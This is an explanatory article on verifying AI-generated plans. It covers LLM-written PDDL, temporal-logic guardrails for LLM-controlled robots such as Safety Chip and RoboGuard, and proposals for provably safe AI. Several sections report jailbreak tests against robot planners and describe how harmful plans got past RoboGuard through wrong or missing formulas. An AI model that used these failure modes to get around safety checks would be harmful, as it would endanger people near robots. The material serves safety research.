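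In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) measured how often such faults matter. Their system writes both files from a short text that names the actions but doesn't state their preconditions. It can call a parser and a planner, and a second language model checks the resulting plan against the text. The researchers then run the final plan in a separate simulation with the correct rules. Any pair of files counts as successful if its plan works, so harmless mismatches aren't counted as failures.

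With the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system found plans for 104 of 106 problems. In the simulation, 95 of these plans worked. The other nine were valid for the generated files but did not solve the real problem. These failures may come from errors in the problem files as well as in the action descriptions. One or two could also come from converting the plan into the simulation's format, since the conversion failed for about 2% of plans known to be correct. With a weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, 31 of 96 plans failed.

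One of the four test domains was new, so the models could not have seen it in training. In it, a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and several rings can be on the same peg. The text doesn't state the common-sense rule that a ring can't be moved while another lies on top of it, and models often left it out. The reviewing model found many of these mistakes. Without it, the success rate in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%.

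A working plan does not prove that the domain file is correct. A file that omits the rule that only the top ring can be moved will still pass if every peg holds at most one ring. The 89.6% success rate that Laule and colleagues report therefore applies to individual plans. Someone who wants to reuse a domain file should also test it with plans that ought to fail, such as one that moves a ring from the bottom of a stack.

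### Frontier models as planners

Both hybrid designs were motivated by language models being bad at planning, which is no longer true of the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL files for 360 new problems in eight domains and asked them to write complete plans without tools. VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, according to the version of the paper that includes it. Scorpion Maidu, a winning planner from the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

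These problems were hard, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for an elevator problem, had 1,729 steps. The researchers also replaced all names with random strings, so that models could not rely on the usual meaning of words like "truck". Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, although its reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names. Older models depend much more on the names. When Debnath and colleagues scrambled the names in 40 small Blocksworld problems, Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%.

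Planners are still useful. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31 problems about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. Planners are also far cheaper to run and still better at finding the shortest plan. A user can run both and keep any plan that passes the validator. Judging by the results for each domain, Gemini and Scorpion Maidu together would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems.

An October 2026 study seems to contradict this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that language models often ignored preconditions. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable problems contained an impossible action. When the models acted step by step as agents, about two thirds of their attempts ended with such an action. The two experiments differ in several ways:

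| | Corrêa and colleagues | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Task description | PDDL files | English text, with the PDDL hidden |
| Problems | 360, many of them very large | 50, of which 10 have no solution |
| What the model does | Writes a whole plan | Writes a whole plan, or acts step by step |
| Best result | 245 of 360 | 31 of 40 solvable problems with a whole plan, 16 of 40 acting step by step |

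The choice of models probably explains most of the difference. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used models that were not trained for long reasoning, because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for such models. GPT-4.1, which also lacks this training, did badly on the problems of Corrêa and colleagues too. The October study is therefore weak evidence about how well current models can plan.

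In its agent tests, all four models succeeded less often when they acted step by step, even though they could have looked up the whole task, made a complete plan and then carried it out. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. The first impossible action ended the attempt, as it might in a hospital or a data centre. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a validator outside the agent check each action before it happens. This would give the agent another chance after choosing an impossible action, but they did not test whether it would use that chance well.

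The models also correctly labeled unsolvable problems in only 32 of 360 attempts. A validator can't show that a problem is unsolvable, because it only checks the plans it is given. A symbolic planner can sometimes prove this by ruling out every possible plan, and some planners produce a certificate that another program can check. This is a good reason to keep a planner even if a model finds plans more often.

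### What an overseer of plans has to read

As models become better planners, finding a plan is less often the hard part. The overseer has to trust the validator and the two files. If the validator has its own correctness proof, as Abdulaziz and Koller's does, the overseer mainly has to trust the files.

If people wrote the files, an overseer can check many plans with little review. Blocksworld has only four actions, so an expert can review them once and rely on them in every future problem. If the same model writes the files and the plan, validity shows only that the plan is consistent with the files. A model that forgot the second goal condition in the three-block problem would write a plan for the incomplete goal, and the plan would count as valid even if it left the second condition unmet.

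The goal is usually the shortest part of the description. In the PDDL 2.1 problems of Rosa and colleagues, the reference files have on average 1.6 goal conditions but 23.4 initial facts and numerical values. A user can read one or two conditions, particularly if a program displays them in fixed English phrases. The initial facts can come from a database or from sensors, or from the game itself, as at Filuta AI. For large problems, taking the facts from such a source is the only practical option, because checking the positions of 477 blocks by hand is unrealistic.

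It also helps to show the user the final state of the plan. In the three-block example, the user would see A on B with C beside them on the table, and would notice the mistake without knowing any PDDL. This doesn't reveal a wrong action description, because the program would use that description to calculate the final state. It also doesn't show what happens earlier in the plan. An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so a rule such as "never carry a block over the operator's hand" has to be written into the actions' preconditions or expressed in temporal logic.

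## Robot plans checked against safety rules in temporal logic

A hospital robot may have to obey a rule such as "do not enter the ward until it has been cleaned". Temporal logic can express this kind of rule about the order of events, but an ordinary PDDL goal can't. Since 2023, several research groups have had language models translate safety rules into temporal logic so that a conventional program can check a robot's plan before the robot moves. The main example here is RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University. Safety Chip, from Brown University, is an earlier system.

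### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic treats a robot's behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step, a "labelling function" lists the basic facts that are true, such as "the robot is in the ward". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define the main operators in terms of this sequence. For any statements P and Q:

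- "Always P" holds if P is true now and at every later step.
- "Eventually P" holds if P is true now or at some later step.
- "P until Q" holds if Q is true now or at some later step, and P is true at every step before that.

Let W mean that the robot is in the ward and C that someone has cleaned the ward. Here are three possible translations of the hospital's rule:

| What happens | Eventually W and eventually C | (Not W) until C | (Not W) weak until C |
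|---|---|---|---|
| Staff clean the ward, then the robot enters | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The robot enters, then staff clean the ward | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| The robot enters and nobody cleans | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Staff clean the ward and the robot stays out | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nobody cleans and the robot stays out | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

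The first translation includes both events but not their order, so it allows the robot to enter a dirty ward. The second uses the standard "until", also called strong until, which requires that the cleaning eventually happen. If nobody ever cleans the ward, the robot violates this version even by waiting in the corridor. Weak until works the same way without this requirement, and is closer to the English sentence.

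Weak until may still not be what the hospital wants, because it stops restricting the robot after the first cleaning, even if the ward gets dirty again. If the robot may enter only while the ward is clean, the formula should be "always, if W, then the ward is clean now".

To check a plan, a program first converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels one step at a time. The automaton for the ward rule has three states and starts in "waiting". It moves to "cleared" when C becomes true, or to "violated" if W is true while C is false, and then stays there. Strong and weak until have the same automaton, but only weak until accepts a plan that ends in "waiting". The choice matters because plans end, whereas the standard definitions assume infinite sequences. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines plan safety with a version of the logic for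 finite sequences.

### Safety Chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, Safety Chip, in which a person writes rules in English. GPT-4 translates each rule into a formula, and an expert checks the translation. The robot's planner, a language model, then proposes one action at a time. A monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and a model generates an explanation of the problem so that the planner can try something else.

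The team tested this in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks such as putting salmon in the fridge, with one to five rules per task. Some rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while others also involved objects.

| Method | Room rules: unsafe runs | Room rules: tasks completed | Object rules: unsafe runs | Object rules: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 62% | 90% | 70% | 94% |
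| Planner with the rules in its prompt | 44% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 16% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 0% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The 0% follows almost automatically from the design, because the monitor took its facts directly from the simulator and a run counted as unsafe only if it violated the automaton. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because they differ only in the expert's review. Mistranslated rules let some unsafe runs through and prevented the robot from finishing many tasks.

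On a real Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules, Safety Chip again had no unsafe runs and completed 98% of tasks. When the rules were only in the prompt, the planner also completed 98% of tasks, but 66% of its runs were unsafe. Yang and colleagues assumed that the expert-checked formulas were correct and that the robot had no mechanical failures.

One example in their translation prompt has the wrong formula. The English rule is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", but the formula forbids picking up A before going to B. If a model copied this pattern, its formula would forbid the robot from cleaning the ward before entering it.

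### How well people read the formulas

Safety Chip depends on experts who can read temporal logic, and they often make mistakes. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 29 researchers who had used the logic before, most of whom worked in formal methods. They got 28% of the answers wrong when translating English into formulas, and 15% when translating formulas into English. Confusing the strong and weak forms of "until" was a common error, especially among students. The researchers made only about 4 errors in 116 answers when they had to decide whether a formula allowed a specific sequence of steps.

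In another experiment, reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right only 45% of the time on average, and they tended to approve inadequate rules.

Even specialists can misplace a word in a formula. In an example from the review by Tumova and colleagues, a robot is supposed to stay off an epoxy floor, but the formula is "not always epoxy" instead of "always not epoxy". A robot could drive across the floor and still satisfy that formula, as long as it left at some point.

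### How RoboGuard checks a plan

In Safety Chip, people have to write down every rule for the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard instead derives specific rules from general ones. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe these steps:

1. A designer writes general rules in English, such as "do not harm others", and describes the commands the robot understands.
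2. The robot's mapping software represents the scene as a graph of regions, objects and the connections between them.
3. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes formulas about the robot's commands. It never sees the user's request, so a hostile user can't talk it out of a rule.
4. A program combines the formulas and converts them into an automaton.
5. The automaton reads the planner's commands in order. If it ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, RoboGuard returns the safety formula in place of the plan.

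If the map shows that ward_1 is dirty, a suitable formula would be "always not goto(ward_1)". A plan of goto(corridor_1) followed by goto(ward_1) then fails at the second command. The formulas refer only to the robot's own commands, so they can't mention cleaning by hospital staff. The language model has to write new formulas when the map changes, so the model, rather than the automaton, keeps track of the order of events here.

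Ravichandran and colleagues say the last step follows the user's plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm keeps either the whole plan or none of it. They prove that the output always obeys the safety formulas, whatever plan the language model proposes, but acknowledge that the robot is only as safe as those formulas.

### Tests of RoboGuard

The team tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner on simulated maps of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park. They phrased each of seven harmful tasks, such as driving into a person or blocking an emergency exit, in ten ways. They gave RoboGuard three general rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful plans from 92.3% to 2.3% when the instructions were designed to get past the planner's own refusals. The share was 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal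 formulas. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks.

In a separate test in the simulated office, step-by-step reasoning about the rules reduced the share of harmful plans that got through from 12.8% to 4.3%.

RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful plans and allowed all ten safe tasks on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. These samples are small. Even if RoboGuard let through 8% of harmful plans on average, it would stop 35 in a row about one time in twenty.

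Other groups have since found higher failure rates. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original hostile tests and added 97 long instructions, most of which combined a harmful request with harmless ones. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) used 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too vague to judge. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 300 safe and 300 unsafe household instructions in a simulator, with several kinds of hostile wording for the unsafe ones.

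| Test | Harmful without RoboGuard | Harmful with RoboGuard | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulated maps | 92.3% | 2.3% | All safe tasks allowed |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, Jackal robot | 100% | 0% | All safe tasks allowed |
| Taheri and colleagues, original harmful tasks | 98.6% | 5.7% | No safe tasks in this test |
| Taheri and colleagues, long instructions | 100% | 9.3% | 16.5% of instructions handled correctly |
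| Obi and colleagues, single commands | Not measured | 39% of unsafe commands accepted | 74.7% of safe commands accepted |
| Wang and colleagues, household simulator | 47.7% | 23.9% | 3.3% of safe instructions stopped (with a different planner) |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the first four rows count harmful plans, while the last counts harm that occurred in the simulator. The groups led by Taheri and Obi were also promoting rival systems, and Obi's group used RoboGuard to judge commands, although its designers built it to check plans. But the original tests probably suited RoboGuard unusually well, because the three rules closely matched the seven harmful tasks, whereas household work involves appliances and objects that are dangerous only in combination.

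Most of these tests used GPT-4o, and a stronger model might write better formulas. But a newer model is not enough by itself. When Taheri and colleagues repeated the original harmful tasks with the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, RoboGuard failed to stop 10% of harmful plans.

The low score on long instructions reflects the practice of accepting or rejecting a plan as a whole. If one request out of five is dangerous, the system also rejects the other four. Stricter checking can block even more safe requests. *RoboSafe* (2025) runs its safety rules as short programs before each action. In the household simulator, it reduced harmful outcomes to 5.8%, the lowest of the six systems tested, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions.

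### Wrong formulas and missing rules

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to an incorrect formula. In one case, the instruction was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The model generated the formula "always not switchoff(oven)", which forbids turning the oven off. The plan satisfied this formula, so RoboGuard accepted it.

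In another case, the formulas forbade switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not moving it away from its power outlet. They also required the detector to end up where the attacker wanted it. This is odd, because the model that writes the formulas should never receive the user's request. The retest may not have reproduced the original system exactly.

Models also reverse conditions when translating ordinary engineering requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), several models often swapped the "if" and "then" of one requirement. A syntax check can't catch this error because the reversed formula is still well-formed. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialized translator whose formulas were well-formed in 93.7% of cases but had the right meaning in only 27.8%.

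A perfect translation doesn't help if no rule covers the danger. RoboGuard accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in simulated scenes by Obi and colleagues. Ten of these scenes lacked important information, which a system that can only accept or reject cannot request. For example, a command to bring someone a bottle breaks no rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what is in the bottle.

### Labels, commands and the real scene

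The proof about RoboGuard concerns a sequence of labels, so if the label "cleaned" is wrong, the robot can enter a dirty ward and still obey the formula. This is an error about the world (W), which neither the automaton nor a better translation can detect.

"Until" rules are especially sensitive to such errors, because a single false label lifts the restriction. Suppose a camera mistakes a dirty ward for a clean one in 2% of its readings, and the robot takes 50 independent readings while it waits. The chance of at least one false "cleaned" reading is then about 64%. The robot could wait for three "cleaned" readings in a row, but this helps less if the same poor lighting affects all of them.

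Missing labels are also a problem. In a demonstration on the Jackal, someone told the robot to collide with a person when its map was still empty. RoboGuard had no formula about people, so it let the robot explore. Only after the mapping software found a person did RoboGuard generate the formula and stop the robot. If the software had overlooked the person, RoboGuard would not have generated the formula. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation.

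*Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) presents a planner that accounts for uncertain labels, but it assumes that the robot's position is known exactly and that its observations of the place where it stands are correct. The planner in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for uncertain labels, and it doesn't require a model of how the sensors err. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets safety margins from errors measured on earlier examples, so that the robot completes its task with a probability the user chooses. Such a guarantee normally requires new scenes to be similar to the earlier ones.

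A command can also take the robot to places that its name doesn't mention. In RoboGuard's tests, goto found the shortest route to its destination by itself. The formula "always not goto(ward_1)" forbids the ward as a destination, but it would allow goto(pharmacy_1) even if the shortest route to the pharmacy led through the ward. Inspect also drives the robot to the object it inspects, so inspect(bed_1) could bring it into the ward too. The model has to account for all these commands when it writes the formulas.

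*EvoPlan* (2026), also tested on a Jackal, avoids this problem by applying its rules to measurements of the robot and its surroundings, though these measurements must be accurate. It uses signal temporal logic, whose basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least one metre". This logic also gives a margin. If the smallest distance during a run was 1.3 metres, the robot obeyed the rule with 0.3 metres to spare.

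### What people can inspect in advance

| Condition | Safety Chip | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The labels obey the formula | The automaton checks this | The automaton checks this |
| The formula means what the rule means | An expert reads it in advance | The model writes it during operation, so only tests can support it |
| The rules cover the danger | People can review the list, and tests can expose gaps | People can review the general rules, and tests can expose gaps |
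| The labels match the scene | Only tests can support this | Only tests can support this |
| The commands do what their names suggest | People can read the descriptions, but only tests show what the robot does | The same |

Safety Chip uses fixed formulas, so people can read them before the robot starts, but someone has to write rules for each new setting. RoboGuard adapts to new settings by itself, so its formulas may take effect before anyone has read them.

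Templates are a compromise between the two. In Obi and colleagues' system, SafeGate, people write general safety conditions for each type of hazard. A language model identifies the hazards in a command and links them to the templates, and the program fills in the object names. If no template fits, the system requests a new one. People can review the templates once, as they can PDDL action descriptions, but the model may still miss a hazard or choose the wrong template. SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, although the same team wrote the initial templates and prepared the test.

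Reviewers can check such templates without relying on the formulas, because a program can show them short sequences of events and the verdict on each, as in the table for the ward rule. A nurse who has never seen temporal logic would notice that the first translation lets the robot in before the cleaners. This kind of review can't establish how often the camera mistakes a dirty ward for a clean one, so the hospital has to measure that in its own wards.

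## Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe

The proofs behind Safety Chip and RoboGuard don't account for how often a robot's camera is wrong. Some researchers want proofs that include such probabilities. They propose describing an AI system and its surroundings together, and proving that the probability of a specified harm stays below a stated limit.

### Proof-carrying machines

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends Necula's proof-carrying code from programs to machines. A chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it meets a specification. Tamper-resistant hardware would apply similar rules to physical actions. If a terrorist group tried to make a virus with AI, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would all need proofs of safety before they could operate.

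AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify a large neural network directly, because its inner workings are too messy. Instead, AI tools would turn what the network has learned into ordinary code.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. The argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable attacker may find that sequence. This reasoning holds for a formal description of a computer, but a real machine may differ from its description. The theorem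 also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof, or that it is short enough to write down, so a system without a known proof may still be safe.

### World model, specification and verifier

The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The researchers also compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

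A guaranteed safe system in their sense needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns the possible results with their probabilities. For things to which nobody can attach a probability, such as what a particular person will do, it can return a whole set of probability distributions. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to show that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. In the simplest case, it proves that

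P(harm) ≤ δ for every probability distribution P that the world model allows,

where δ is the accepted risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 1–3: tests, from improvised to partly randomized |
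| 2: machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 4–5: automated searches for failures |
| 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for limited kinds of safety | 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever |
| 4: models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | 4: logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | 8: searches with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
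| 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |
| | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |
| | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough if a proof checker can confirm the proof. But the guarantee is limited by its weakest part, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

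### A limit for a hospital pharmacy

The paper's eight examples range from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate, but none includes numbers. An invented case shows where the numbers would come from.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system manage its stock of a drug. A delivery is due every Monday and refills the stock to a level the system chooses. A larger stock costs more, and some of it expires. Harm means running out of the drug at any point during the year, and the hospital accepts a 0.1% risk of this. According to the world model, the hospital uses at most 100 doses a week, and each delivery fails with a probability of at most 2%, whatever happened in earlier weeks.

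The system chooses a stock of 300 doses. This lasts three weeks, so the pharmacy can run out only after three failed deliveries in a row. As its proof, the system supplies a risk score for each situation, where p = 0.02 and r is the number of deliveries left in the year:

| Failed deliveries in a row | Risk score |
|---|---|
| 0 | rp³ |
| 1 | rp³ + p² |
| 2 | rp³ + p |
| 3 (the pharmacy runs out) | 1 |

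The verifier checks that the score never rises on average from one delivery to the next. If the last delivery arrived, the average score after the next one is

p · ((r − 1)p³ + p²) + (1 − p) · (r − 1)p³ = rp³,

which equals the current score. From the next two rows the score falls slightly on average. A failure probability below 2% only lowers these averages. Since the score is 1 when the pharmacy runs out, the probability of running out can't be higher than the score at the start of the year, which is 52 × 0.02³, or about 0.04%. The verifier accepts the plan. With a stock of 200 doses, two failures would be enough, the corresponding limit would be about 2.1%, and the verifier would reject it.

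| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly use | 100 doses | Hospital records, plus a margin |
| Probability that a delivery fails | At most 2% | Delivery records |
| Accepted risk | 0.1% a year | A decision by the hospital or a regulator |
| Proved risk | 0.04% a year | The verifier |

If failures are independent, about 150 deliveries without a failure would support the 2% figure with 95% confidence. But failures may cluster. During a long strike, for example, a delivery might have a 50% chance of failing if the previous one failed. The pharmacy would then run out in about one year in five, even if deliveries that followed a successful one failed only 2% of the time. The verifier would reject the 300-dose plan if the world model included strikes, but it can't detect that the model omits them.

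Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% a week, the model has about a 94.9% chance of staying correct all year. The 5.1% chance of an error is more than 100 times the proved risk. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the hospital would need to know that its model fails less than once in about 1,700 years, and no delivery records go back far enough to show that.

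### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed this approach with £59 million. David Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through "gatekeepers" that check its output.

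ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, intended to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also funded six teams on social questions, such as how specifications can reflect the values of the people they affect. In 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announced a £14.2 million funding call for the software and its human interface. Nine further teams began work on applications that April, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

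In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had reserved £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. Frontier models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to the tools for writing and checking formal models.

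In 2026 ARIA changed the programme again, dropping the planned second phase of applications in the physical world and turning to cybersecurity. One of the programme's assumptions had been that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA now considered it false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient to powerful AI, rather than to restrict how such AI reaches users.

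The new direction also makes the proofs easier. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made only by sending data to a computer have a limited range of entry points, which people can in principle describe completely. The call excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information, such as through a chip's power use. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage would remain even if every proof succeeded.

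The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use. Each eight-week cycle therefore includes a week in which an independent group attacks the component that the teams have spent six weeks building and verifying. The teams review the results in the last week. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, which are due to finish by the end of November 2027.

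As of early December 2026, ARIA's programme page doesn't mention any AI system that operates under a proved limit on real-world harm. The most concrete result on the page comes from a team working on drug supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and is now working with companies to test its ideas.

### Specifying harm

The case for guaranteed safe AI assumes that people can specify harm, that they can model the world well enough, that someone can find the proof, and that the system will stay within what the model covers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, disputes all of these assumptions except that someone can find the proof.

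As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Someone has to choose the default and score every outcome between 0 and 1.

These choices can decide the verdict. Suppose the pharmacy has one dose left, and two patients need it equally. If the specification scores each patient separately, giving the dose to one harms the other, so a rule against causing harm forbids every option. If it gives the whole hospital one score, neither choice causes harm, because neither is better than the other. Running out of the drug counts as a bad outcome if the default is normal service, but it may not if the default is a national shortage. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This would allow for the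 shortage, but someone would still have to work out how the pharmacy would have managed without the system.

Harm is even harder to define when a system can affect many people. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server by sending an innocent-looking series of requests. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might contact.

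Proponents reply that many useful specifications are narrow, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens, or that a chip works only in a permitted region. They also argue that other approaches to AI safety have to formalize what a system should aim for, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. This second argument is only partly convincing, because developers can train a model on human judgments without writing down a definition of harm, although they don't get a proof that way. The narrow specifications are more promising, but each covers only a specific harm, so a proof that a machine can't make smallpox doesn't show that it can't make a new virus.

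### Modelling the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

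The dispute is sharpest over DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body over several years. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

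Dickson's objection applies to the 2024 paper's proposal for an AI system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. It doesn't apply to the paper's weaker suggestion of synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, because checking for these pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. One commenter cites the weaker suggestion to accuse Dickson of attacking a straw man.

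Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers' models rest on it. He added that people can design new systems so that proofs about them are feasible. Another commenter answered that engineers mostly use measurements and separate approximations for each problem. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, but it helps only with what people can design or choose, such as a hospital's stock level, and not with the hospital's patients.

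Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps an overseer, who can challenge a written assumption such as the 2% failure rate, but it doesn't make the assumption true. The second is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow so easily, because an AI system can correct its plan as it goes and needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route. Systems can also do harm by accident, without predicting anything well.

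*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research goal but says that the world models this requires "remain challenging to construct".

### Finding the proof

In 2024, people could reasonably doubt that anyone would be able to produce the proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, had taken about 27 person-years. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 went well beyond that level.

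AI has also become better at writing verified programs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When models had to write both the program and its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Today's models would probably do better. In all these tasks, however, someone had already written the specification.

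Proving something about a neural network that controls a physical system is a different kind of problem. Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that such a network keeps a power grid stable. An alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate that is easy to check, which serves the same purpose as the pharmacy's risk scores. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world using only such code instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

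AI-written proofs have therefore greatly strengthened this premise, at least for software and mathematics, but they provide no direct evidence for the other three. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would help enough with models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle that doubt, because proving it requires no world model and mathematicians had already agreed on its statement.

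Proofs that are easy to produce can still help with modelling indirectly. The hospital could check the 300-dose plan against a hundred world models, some with strikes and some with surges in demand, and see which assumptions the guarantee depends on. It would still have to decide which models were realistic.

### Staying within the model

A correct proof about a machine helps only if it describes the machine in use. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesizer could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no hidden back door. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann lists the same question among the programme's open problems. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

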